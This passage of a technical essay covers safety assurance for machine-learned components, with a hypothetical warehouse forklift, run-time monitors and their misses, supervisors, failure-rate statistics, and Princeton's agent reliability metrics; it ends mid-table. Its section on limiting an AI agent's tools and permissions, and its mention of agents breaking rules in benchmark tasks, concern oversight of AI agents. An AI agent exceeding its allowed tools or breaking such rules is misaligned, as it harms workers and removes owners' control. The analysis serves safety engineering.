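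Developers may also draw the boundaries in the wrong place. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance defined an operating domain for a self-parking car using measurements of light, visibility in fog, and rainfall. Simulated runs can reveal failures inside such boundaries, so they fitted a decision tree to the runs to find better boundaries. In one branch, the rules exclude speeds above 43.79 km/h but readmit speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is no heavier than 1.84 centimetres per hour. An engineer would have no reason to allow 60 km/h in such rain but forbid 50. The simulator probably produced too few informative runs at the higher speeds, so boundaries learned from data need checking too.

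### What the truck permits and what the network sees

The truck can be inside its domain while its camera produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Aviation engineers address this by defining a second domain for the learned component. EASA calls this second domain the "operational design domain" and calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain". Car makers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle.

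To set the learned component's operating ranges, the applicant takes each operating condition of the system, works out what it means for the model's input data, and records the link. The applicant then adds parameters that exist only in the data, such as a camera's brightness and contrast or the blur caused by vibration. The component may have narrower ranges than the system, such as stricter weather limits, if the model performs well enough only within them. Occasionally its ranges are wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model. Specialists check that the list and the ranges are complete, and the developers collect their data to match.

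Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), who include engineers at Thales and Airbus, call this a data-centric approach and contrast it with the car industry's scenario-based domains. The approach isn't yet routine. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on translating the system's assumptions into requirements for the component.

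The forklift can stay within its permitted domain and still receive images outside its training distribution. Suppose its camera is 640 pixels wide and covers 64 degrees, or 10 pixels per degree. In dim light the shutter stays open for 20 milliseconds. A forklift turning at 30 degrees per second rotates by 0.6 degrees in that time, which blurs a picker across 6 pixels. In bright light the shutter needs only 5 milliseconds, and the blur is 1.5 pixels. If no training image had more than 2 pixels of blur, every picker seen during a turn at a dim junction is an out-of-distribution input, even though the domain permits both dim light and junctions.

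Engineers who define the component's domain would notice this, since they have to give a range for blur. They could require the truck to turn at no more than 10 degrees per second in dim light, which keeps the blur to 2 pixels. EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another.

Defining the operating domain with more parameters won't help with situations that nobody thought of. For example, a picker carrying a shop mannequin to the returns desk is within the domain, but probably no training image shows a person carrying a mannequin.

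### Monitors that notice an exit

A run-time monitor is a separate check that detects unsafe conditions during use and triggers a fallback. Simple sensors are enough to monitor some limits. A light meter can detect when an aisle has dropped below 50 lux, and the truck's position on a floor plan shows when the truck has reached the loading dock. Conventional assurance works for such checks.

A system needs an out-of-distribution detector to recognise unfamiliar images. A common design measures how much each image differs from the training data, much as surprise adequacy does, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Researchers often compare detectors at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. On a truck that takes ten images a second, rejecting the other 5% would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to about five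 an hour if the errors were independent, but consecutive images are so similar that the actual number would be higher. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it lets more unfamiliar images through.

An unfamiliar image also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Version B may correctly detect the picker with the mannequin, yet miss a kneeling picker who looks much like the training images.

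Other monitors check the network's output against a rule. Yang and Wang tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator (*Taming Silent Failures*, 2025). The rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the video frames. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without an error message, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had vanished.

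These are good results from small samples. With 31 failures, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 21%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be up to 3.6% per run. At that rate, a truck making 500 trips a shift would stop needlessly 18 times.

The two missed failures are more troubling. In both, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute the misses to a gap in the rule and propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor can apply that rule only if it already has information about who is a real pedestrian, which is available in the simulator but not on the road. Similarly, a monitor that receives only the network's output can't detect the failure when version B never marks a kneeling picker, because nothing in the output changes. To catch that failure,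 the monitor needs its own means of detecting the picker.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the monitor in Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the investigation was still open in July, so the fault has not been confirmed.

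### A backup, a supervisor or several networks

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safer system around a learned component. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft, explains when each applies.

If engineers have a simple conventional function that they know is safe, they can use it as a backup, even if it works less well than the network or can only stop. In the warehouse, version B would normally control the braking, and an alarm from the light meter or the out-of-distribution detector would hand control to version A's scanner. The scanner would not take over if version B missed a kneeling picker and neither monitor raised an alarm.

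A supervisor doesn't wait for an alarm. It knows which actions are safe and overrides all others, all the time. With the truck's reaction time of 0.3 seconds and its braking of 2 metres per second every second, a supervisor could hold the speed $v$ to

$$v \le -0.6+\sqrt{0.36+4d}$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest object that the scanner detects ahead. At 3.15 metres the limit is 3 metres per second, and at 1 metre it is about 1.5. The truck can then stop short of any stationary object that the scanner detects, whatever the network does. (For people walking towards the truck, the engineers would have to add a margin.) The truck would also slow down near a pallet instead of stopping 3.5 metres away, which gives the owner back some of the time that version A wastes.

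Egawa and Mariani reserve redundancy for cases where engineers know of no safe backup or safe limits. Several learned components then do the same job, and a voter combines their answers. Developers can use separate teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors or hardware to make the components fail on different inputs. Suppose each of two networks misses one picker in 1,000, and the truck stops if either network detects someone. If the misses are independent, both networks miss only one picker in a million. If the second network misses 30% of the people the first one misses, both miss 300 in a million.

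Experience with ordinary software suggests that systems rarely fail independently of each other. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Two networks trained on warehouse images probably have similar trouble detecting kneeling people. Adding a heat-sensing camera would be better than running a second network on the same camera, but someone would still have to measure how often the heat-sensing system and the first network fail together.

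### When the learned part can carry less of the burden

With the supervisor in place, the engineers can base the safety claim on the scanner and a one-line formula. They then need much less evidence about the network, because its mistakes cause delays rather than deaths. This arrangement corresponds to the lower usage levels in TR 5469, and is probably the most effective way to reduce the assurance burden of a learned component without understanding it better.

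A conventional fallback works only if it can detect the danger by its own means, act in time, and reach a safe state that the learned part can't block. It also helps if the learned part is fairly reliable. Suppose the fallback fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If it is needed once a day, it will fail about once in 27 years, but if it is needed a hundred times a day, it will fail about once every 100 days.

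The safe state is often the hardest of these conditions to meet. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, sort fallbacks by the state they end in. A fail-safe system stops, a fail-degraded one continues within tighter limits, and a fail-operational one has enough duplicate equipment to carry on as before. They also grade the handover to the fallback, from T0 for a seamless transfer to T3 where no fallback is defined or achievable. They compare the grade claimed for the design with the grade the evidence supports in a particular scene. A truck designed to pull over reliably might have grade T1, but beside a blocked shoulder it could drop to T3. Under their scheme, a gap of two grades invalidates the claim for that situation unless the developers change the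 design or the domain.

The forklift is an easier case because it can nearly always stop safely, though braking hard on a ramp with a raised load might tip the load onto someone. A car that stopped for every unidentified object on a freeway would cause rear-end collisions, and an aircraft on its final approach can't stop at all. A safety claim can rest on a conventional rule only where the rule is safe enough and merely too crude to be useful. Where the rule is itself dangerous, safety depends on the learned component, however the system is arranged.

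### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo twice allowed its cars back on freeways after taking them off, and then took them off again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's own chronology. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and on 16 June began to install new software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the car when it might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

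The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and for now the only remedy is to keep them off freeways.

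Waymo doesn't state in the July report whether closed lanes were inside its domain, but excluding them would have made little difference. To obey a rule against entering closed lanes, a car has to recognise the closure from cones and signs, which the cars failed to do. Such a limit gives no independent protection, because the system being limited also has to detect the boundary. A ban on freeways works because a car needs only a map and its own position to obey it, but it is much cruder, since it rules out every freeway trip, including those on roads with no construction.

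Detection alone would not have been enough either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers another recall, describes how in April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to narrow what it calls the "approved scope of operation".

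Waymo says the May incidents happened because its cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It doesn't specify how much of that behaviour was learned, which limits what the incidents can show about learned systems. According to Rivers, the company also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a system can have an excellent average record and still be hard to predict in ordinary situations such as roadworks.

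### An agent has no aisle to stay in

Version D's trucks can have the same physical domain as the others, but the agent that directs them also works with language. Its inputs are orders, messages from workers and replies from other software, and nobody can set a range for these as they can for light or speed. The owner might restrict the agent to "normal warehouse orders", but someone or something has to interpret each message to decide whether it is normal, and that would probably be another language model. The owner would then depend on learned behaviour to detect the boundary, as Waymo did with the cones. People also keep finding new uses for a general-purpose agent. For example, a worker might ask it to rearrange the night shift when nobody has assessed it for that task.

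The owner can limit what the agent is able to do. EASA's guidance on teams of people and AI has a close parallel, the "allocation scheme", which is the full set of tasks that a system may ever receive. A system that manages an aircraft's altitude might have access only to the flaps and the thrust. For version D, the scheme could include proposing routes and speeds but exclude switching off scanners, changing the map of occupied aisles or installing software. The owner could also give the agent a separate account for each task, so that permission to read the staff rota doesn't come with permission to change it.

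Limits like these make the harm easier to predict, but the behaviour only slightly easier. If the agent has 4 tools instead of 12, the number of possible sequences of five calls falls from 248,832 to 1,024. Nobody can say which sequence it will choose, but if the agent has no way to switch off a scanner, an assessor can rule that out without understanding how the agent makes decisions. The hand-written program that checks its commands is a supervisor in the sense of TR 5469, and it can provide much of the support for the claim that the trucks are safe.

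The protection from limiting an agent's tools depends on how narrow each tool is. A tool that sets a truck's speed between 0 and 2 metres per second does one thing. A tool that runs code can do anything its account is permitted to do, and a tool that sends messages can ask a worker to open a gate that the agent can't open itself. Actions that are each permitted can also be dangerous in combination. Twenty trucks could each follow an approved route at an approved speed, park in an approved bay, and together block the fire exit. A supervisor that checks one command at a time would approve every command, so someone has to anticipate the blocked exit and write a rule for the whole fleet.

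## How much evidence does a low failure rate take?

Limits on the aisle or on an agent's tools reduce how much safety depends on a learned component, but it often still depends on it in part. If version B's network still has to detect the pickers, an assessor needs to know how often it misses one. The most direct way to find out is to run it many times and count the misses.

### Counting failure-free trials

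Suppose the brake fails with probability $p$ each time someone steps into the truck's path. The probability that it gets through $n$ such encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see no failures can reject a given $p$ once a brake that bad would have had only a small chance, $\alpha$, of such a clean record. They therefore need

$$(1-p)^n\le\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

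The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the testers need roughly $3/p$ encounters without a failure. A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 encounters therefore requires about 30,000. If ten trucks each meet 20 people a day, that takes 150 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters. A claim of one failure in a million would take the same trucks 41 years, even with no failures.

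Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. If each hour counts as a trial, the formula gives 3 billion hours, which a thousand aircraft flying continuously would take about 342 years to complete.

Road deaths are also rare, at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

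### What the formula takes for granted

The trials have to be independent. Thirty thousand video frames of one picker are closer to one trial than to 30,000, and even separate encounters may involve the same few people in the same jackets.

The tests also have to match the operational profile. Suppose version B misses every kneeling picker and nobody else. In the warehouse, one encounter in 100 involves a kneeling picker, but in the test, volunteers kneel in only one encounter in 100,000. Version B then has a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 trials, though it will fail in one encounter in 100 in use.

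Even a test set that matches the profile exactly contains few examples of the rarer situations. Among 30,000 ordinary encounters, about 300 would involve someone kneeling. If the network got all of them right, the formula would only support the claim that it misses no more than one kneeling person in 100. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to a single overall failure probability for this reason. Their method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimates the failure probability and its uncertainty separately for each. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. An assessor can see which situations need more evidence, but someone still has to collect it. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation.

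Testers must also be able to tell a failure from a success. If version B misses a picker who then steps aside, the log shows an ordinary trip. Needless stops are hard to recognise too, because once the truck has braked, nobody sees what would have happened if it hadn't. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how an assessor has to reconstruct this from data recorded before the stop. It also finds that logs which count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

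Finally, the system has to stay the same while the evidence is gathered. Waymo's cars have driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, but they did so with many versions of the software and in a growing number of cities.

On a safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones complained that Kalra and Paddock had made simplistic assumptions and seemed to have picked their numbers to suit the conclusion. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that such assumptions are normally wrong but still useful, because they describe the best case, in which every mile counts as evidence. A company that falls short even in that case has clearly claimed too much. That seems right for a company that relies on mileage alone, but every company knows more than its cars' mileage, and that other knowledge can change the number of miles needed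 a good deal.

### Why testing runs out

The case against relying on tests for the most demanding targets dates from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years. They then examined ways to shorten the test.

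Engineers might fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear. The waits grow longer because the faults that cause failures most often are found first.

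Engineers might instead run separately written versions side by side. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that such versions often fail together, and Butler and Finelli add that nobody could test whether they do at very low failure rates. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the pair's reliability a thousandfold.

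Faster testing can help if a system rarely has to act. For a system that receives one input a day, testers could reach the same target in 1.3 years by Butler and Finelli's formula if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Faster testing is more promising for the forklift brake, because a computer can process a recorded encounter much faster than a picker can walk through one. But each test needs a new encounter, and someone has to judge whether the answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

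Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a successful test. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure should put the probability of a further $t$ hours without failure at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After surviving 1,000 hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving another million. An assessor who is much more confident than this after a 1,000-hour test must have had most of that confidence before the test began.

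That confidence has to come from knowledge of the design and the development process, and Littlewood and Strigini found these sources weaker than engineers tend to assume. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an assessor with no other information should still expect an 8% chance of failure next time. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggested designing plants and vehicles so that safety never depends on a piece of software being that reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time followed this approach by ruling out any assumed failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which is about what 30,000 failure-free trials can support.

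According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Learned components make a low failure rate harder to demonstrate. Before testing a conventional system, engineers gain confidence in it from a simple design, small changes to trusted products and a well-understood theory of how it works. A neural network offers little of this, so assessors have to rely more on tests, and tests alone are insufficient for the strictest targets even in conventional systems.

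### How much prior knowledge is worth

A small example shows what weak prior knowledge costs. Suppose an assessor believes that a system fails either once in 100,000 trials or once in 1,000, and wants to be 99% sure of the better case. Each failure-free trial slightly favours the better case. After $n$ of them,

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\left(\frac{1-0.00001}{1-0.001}\right)^n$$

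An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 99 to 1, so the trials have to multiply the odds by 11, which takes about 2,400 trials. The table gives the same calculation for weaker starting beliefs and for a worse case of one failure in 10,000.

| Belief in the better case before testing | Trials needed if the worse case is 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed if the worse case is 1 in 10,000 |
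|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,400 | 27,000 |
| 50% | 4,600 | 51,000 |
| 10% | 6,900 | 75,000 |

Lowering the starting belief from 90% to 10% nearly triples the number of trials needed, but making the feared failure ten times rarer multiplies it by eleven. This is because the starting belief enters the calculation only through a logarithm, while the number of trials is almost inversely proportional to the feared failure rate.

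An assessor who can't see how a network works might therefore need more trials for two reasons. Starting at 50% instead of 90% adds about 2,200 trials in the first column. Having to consider a hidden fault that shows up only once in 10,000 trials raises the total to about 24,000, even from a 90% start. The second reason seems more important for learned components, because a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 encounters will soon show up, but a failure to detect a rare kind of picker may not.

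In the first column, a failure is 100 times as likely in the worse case as in the better one, so it takes about 4,600 further clean trials to offset a single failure.

Real assessors have to consider more than two possible failure rates, and they can seldom justify a probability for each one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only part of this information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for self-driving cars, in which the assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method calculates confidence in the claim from the set that supports it least.

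After a record with no failures, the worst set of beliefs has only two possible rates, as in the small example. One is the goal $\epsilon$, with probability $\theta$. The other is just above the claimed limit $p$, with all the remaining doubt. If the doubt concerned some terrible failure rate, a modest number of clean miles would remove it, but a rate barely worse than the claim is very hard to rule out. The number of clean miles needed for a confidence $c$ is then approximately

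$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The goal was for cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim to be supported was that they are at least as safe. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the goal has been met needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the claim. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two, but their 95% confidence means that a car less safe than human drivers would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas the assessor's 95% is the probability that this car is at least as safe.

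The conservative method can also be much stricter than the classical one. To support a claim that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's approach requires about 5 billion miles. If 43 people died during the test, an assessor using the conservative method would need 79 billion miles, even after starting 90% confident that the cars met the goal. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than the original goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the cars were safer than that.

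The obvious weakness is the 90%, because a company that writes down 90% instead of 10% needs 407 million fewer miles of driving. Zhao and colleagues want the figure to come from evidence, such as the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Their main example is a car whose learned system is backed up by a simple conventional safety system that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. On the forklift, the scanner would supervise the network in this way. A developer with only a network has much less evidence for the figure, and I would want someone outside the company to set it.

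### What survives a retraining

Failure-free trials are evidence about the version tested. Suppose the engineers retrain version B every month while the ten trucks still meet 200 people a day. Each version meets about 6,000 people, so even a month without failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is no higher than one in 2,000. A larger fleet would help, as long as every truck ran the same version. Version C's parameters change so often that its service record is almost no evidence about the current ones.

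Retraining can also change more than the engineers intended. Ladkin cites work by Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge, which found networks whose decisions depend on the order of their training data. Repairs to conventional software carry some of this risk too. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

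Still, throwing away all the old evidence would be wasteful if the new version is very probably as good. Zhao and colleagues calculated what the old miles are worth when a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death gets new software:

| Confidence that the new software is no worse | New miles without a death needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
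| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is odd, because the old software originally needed only 69 million miles. This happens because the assessor started with a 90% belief that the old software met its goal, but has only a weaker, comparative belief about the new software. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the result with a fresh assessment. If the engineers can directly justify a 90% belief about the new software, starting again is better.

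A longer clean record for the old software can even raise the requirement, because it suggests that the old software was exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new software to be worse.

A related calculation in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) covers an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving. Even for an assessor who was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The paper leaves changes to the car itself for later work. Retraining is probably a harder case, because weather records can show that summer has fewer dangerous conditions, but no comparable record exists for a new set of parameters.

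The forklift's engineers could get some of the missing confidence by running the new network on recordings of old encounters. If it marks everyone the old network marked, they have a reason to think it is no worse. This evidence is weaker if they keep retraining until a network passes, because the recordings then in effect become training data.

Old test results raise a similar problem. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) studied 714 public machine-learning pipelines to see when developers can safely keep a result after changing something. It found that safety depends mainly on whether the developers had listed everything the result depends on. Suppose the test on kneeling people used an image-shrinking script that nobody listed. If an engineer later changes the script, the safety case will contain a result for a component that no longer exists. In the study, adding to the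 lists automatically recovered most of the safety lost through incomplete lists, with little downside.

The list is longer for version D. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) defines the tested system to include the model's parameters, standing instructions, settings for choosing words, searchable documents, filters and the routing of requests. A supplier can change any of these without telling the warehouse. The owner's contract could require notice of every change, but the owner would then need time to repeat the trials before each change took effect.

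### An integrity level for AI?

Braband, of the railway supplier Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that learned components should not have integrity levels of their own, even if they are hard to test. In their view, an assessor sets the level by treating the control system as a black box and asking what would happen if it failed. The consequences are the same for a relay, a program or a neural network, so a brake that needs SIL 3 needs it whatever is inside. Only the rules for showing that the brake has reached that level may have to differ.

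They also criticise Putzer's 2019 proposal for an AI failure rate, $\lambda_{AI}$, meant to resemble the hazard rates of functional safety, because the rate has no concise definition. To measure it for a network, someone would first have to say what counts as a failure and in which warehouse. Otherwise, two laboratories could both measure the same network correctly and publish rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

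Their alternative is to give the AI part of the existing allowance for random failures. At SIL 1, a safety function may fail in at most one demand out of ten. In their example, hardware and the AI each get half of this allowance, or 0.05. The AI's half has to cover both its estimated error rate, here at most 0.025, and the chance that the estimate is wrong. At SIL 4, the whole allowance is one failure in 10,000 demands. If the AI got half of that, testers would need about 60,000 demands without a failure.

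The example classifier sorts objects by a single number whose statistical distribution the engineers already know, whereas nobody knows the distribution of warehouse images. Treating the errors as random is also a modelling choice. A frozen network's errors are systematic and depend on the inputs, so the allowance would hold only for one operational profile.

Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that this is far from practice. They considered relying on a record of safe use instead, which they say would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. By the formula, these figures correspond to the strict end of SIL 1 but the lenient end of SIL 4. They expect few products to accumulate such records. To avoid a long assessment, they recommend either keeping AI out of safety functions or having a simple conventional system check every dangerous decision. They also challenge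 colleagues to produce an acceptable safety argument for a classifier that only has to separate two sets of points on a flat surface.

Ladkin criticises TR 5469 at an earlier step, its description of what the assessor is testing. TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model, which contains knowledge about some subject, and an ordinary algorithm that uses it. Ladkin calls such a model an "oracular subsystem" because the rest of the system queries it and acts on its answers. Version B fits this description well. The truck's program queries the network about whether anyone is in the path, and a line of ordinary code applies the brake if the output is yes.

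NASA's modified F-15 does not fit this description, because its adaptive network was part of the controller rather than a source of answers for it. The network helped produce the commands that moved the control surfaces. TR 5469 says the algorithm usually plays no safety role of its own, whereas a wrong command from an adaptive controller can endanger the aircraft directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's considerations don't apply to adaptive control as they stand. Part of the argument is narrow, because it relies on the output being a "prediction", which the drafters gave only as an example, but the difference in safety role is a stronger reason.

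It also affects what testers can count. With an oracle, they can list the questions the rest of the system will send it and measure how often the answers are wrong. Counting wrong answers is easiest in what Ladkin calls a precise domain, where every question has a definite answer in the real world. "Is there a person within 3.15 metres?" nearly always has one. A controller's commands, by contrast, change the situations it meets next, so one early mistake can lead to a series of bad inputs, and testers have to treat the entire run as a single trial. They have to do this for Version D, and many of its decisions, such as which route to take, have no definite right answer.

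## Can the unpredictability of today's AI models and agents be measured?

Suppose the warehouse owner tests two agents for version D on the same 100 kinds of order, and each completes 60% of them. The steady agent always completes the same 60 kinds and fails the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of completing an order of any kind. A benchmark that runs each order once would give the two agents about the same score.

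The two agents need different supervision. The owner can run each kind of order once to find the 40 kinds that the steady agent fails, then send those to a person. Retrying a failed order won't help. With the erratic agent, no kind of order is safe to leave unchecked, but retrying often helps. Five tries will produce at least one good plan with probability $1-0.4^5$, or 99%, which is useful if someone can recognise a good plan. But if the owner needs five successes in a row, the erratic agent will achieve that only 8% of the time.

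### The Princeton metrics

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University set out to measure differences of this kind. They borrowed four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. The February version covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models released over 24 months, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

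Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and combine several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds in a simulated database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

Every agent attempted every task five times. Where the supplier allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero, which stops a model from choosing its words at random. Results still varied between runs, because busy servers do the same arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding. The team also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the formats of dates and data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

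The table shows how each metric works and the range of scores in November 2026 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Range for 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent took each type of action | 0.77–0.90 |
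| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that would have to change to turn one run into another | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the spread of costs, times and so on, divided by their average | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Changed formats | The same, with changed formats | 0.82–1.00 |
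| Robustness | Reworded instructions | The same, with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Probability that the agent was more confident about a random success than about a random failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure | 0.43–0.84 |
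| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

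Calibration and discrimination can differ a great deal. If an agent succeeds on 70% of its orders and reports 70% confidence in every one, its calibration is perfect. But the warehouse owner can't tell from these reports which orders to check, and the agent's discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing.

### A fault in the consistency formula

The February version calculated outcome consistency differently. For a task with $K$ runs, it used

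$$1-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance, which divides by $K-1$ instead of $K$. If three runs out of five succeed, the sample variance is 0.30 and $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is 0.24. Their ratio is 1.25, so the formula gives −0.25. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that explained the scores, stated that the result was then clipped to between 0 and 1, which makes it 0. Four successes out of five also give a ratio of 1.25. In fact, every mixed result does, because the ratio is always $K/(K-1)$.

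| Successes in five runs | February formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
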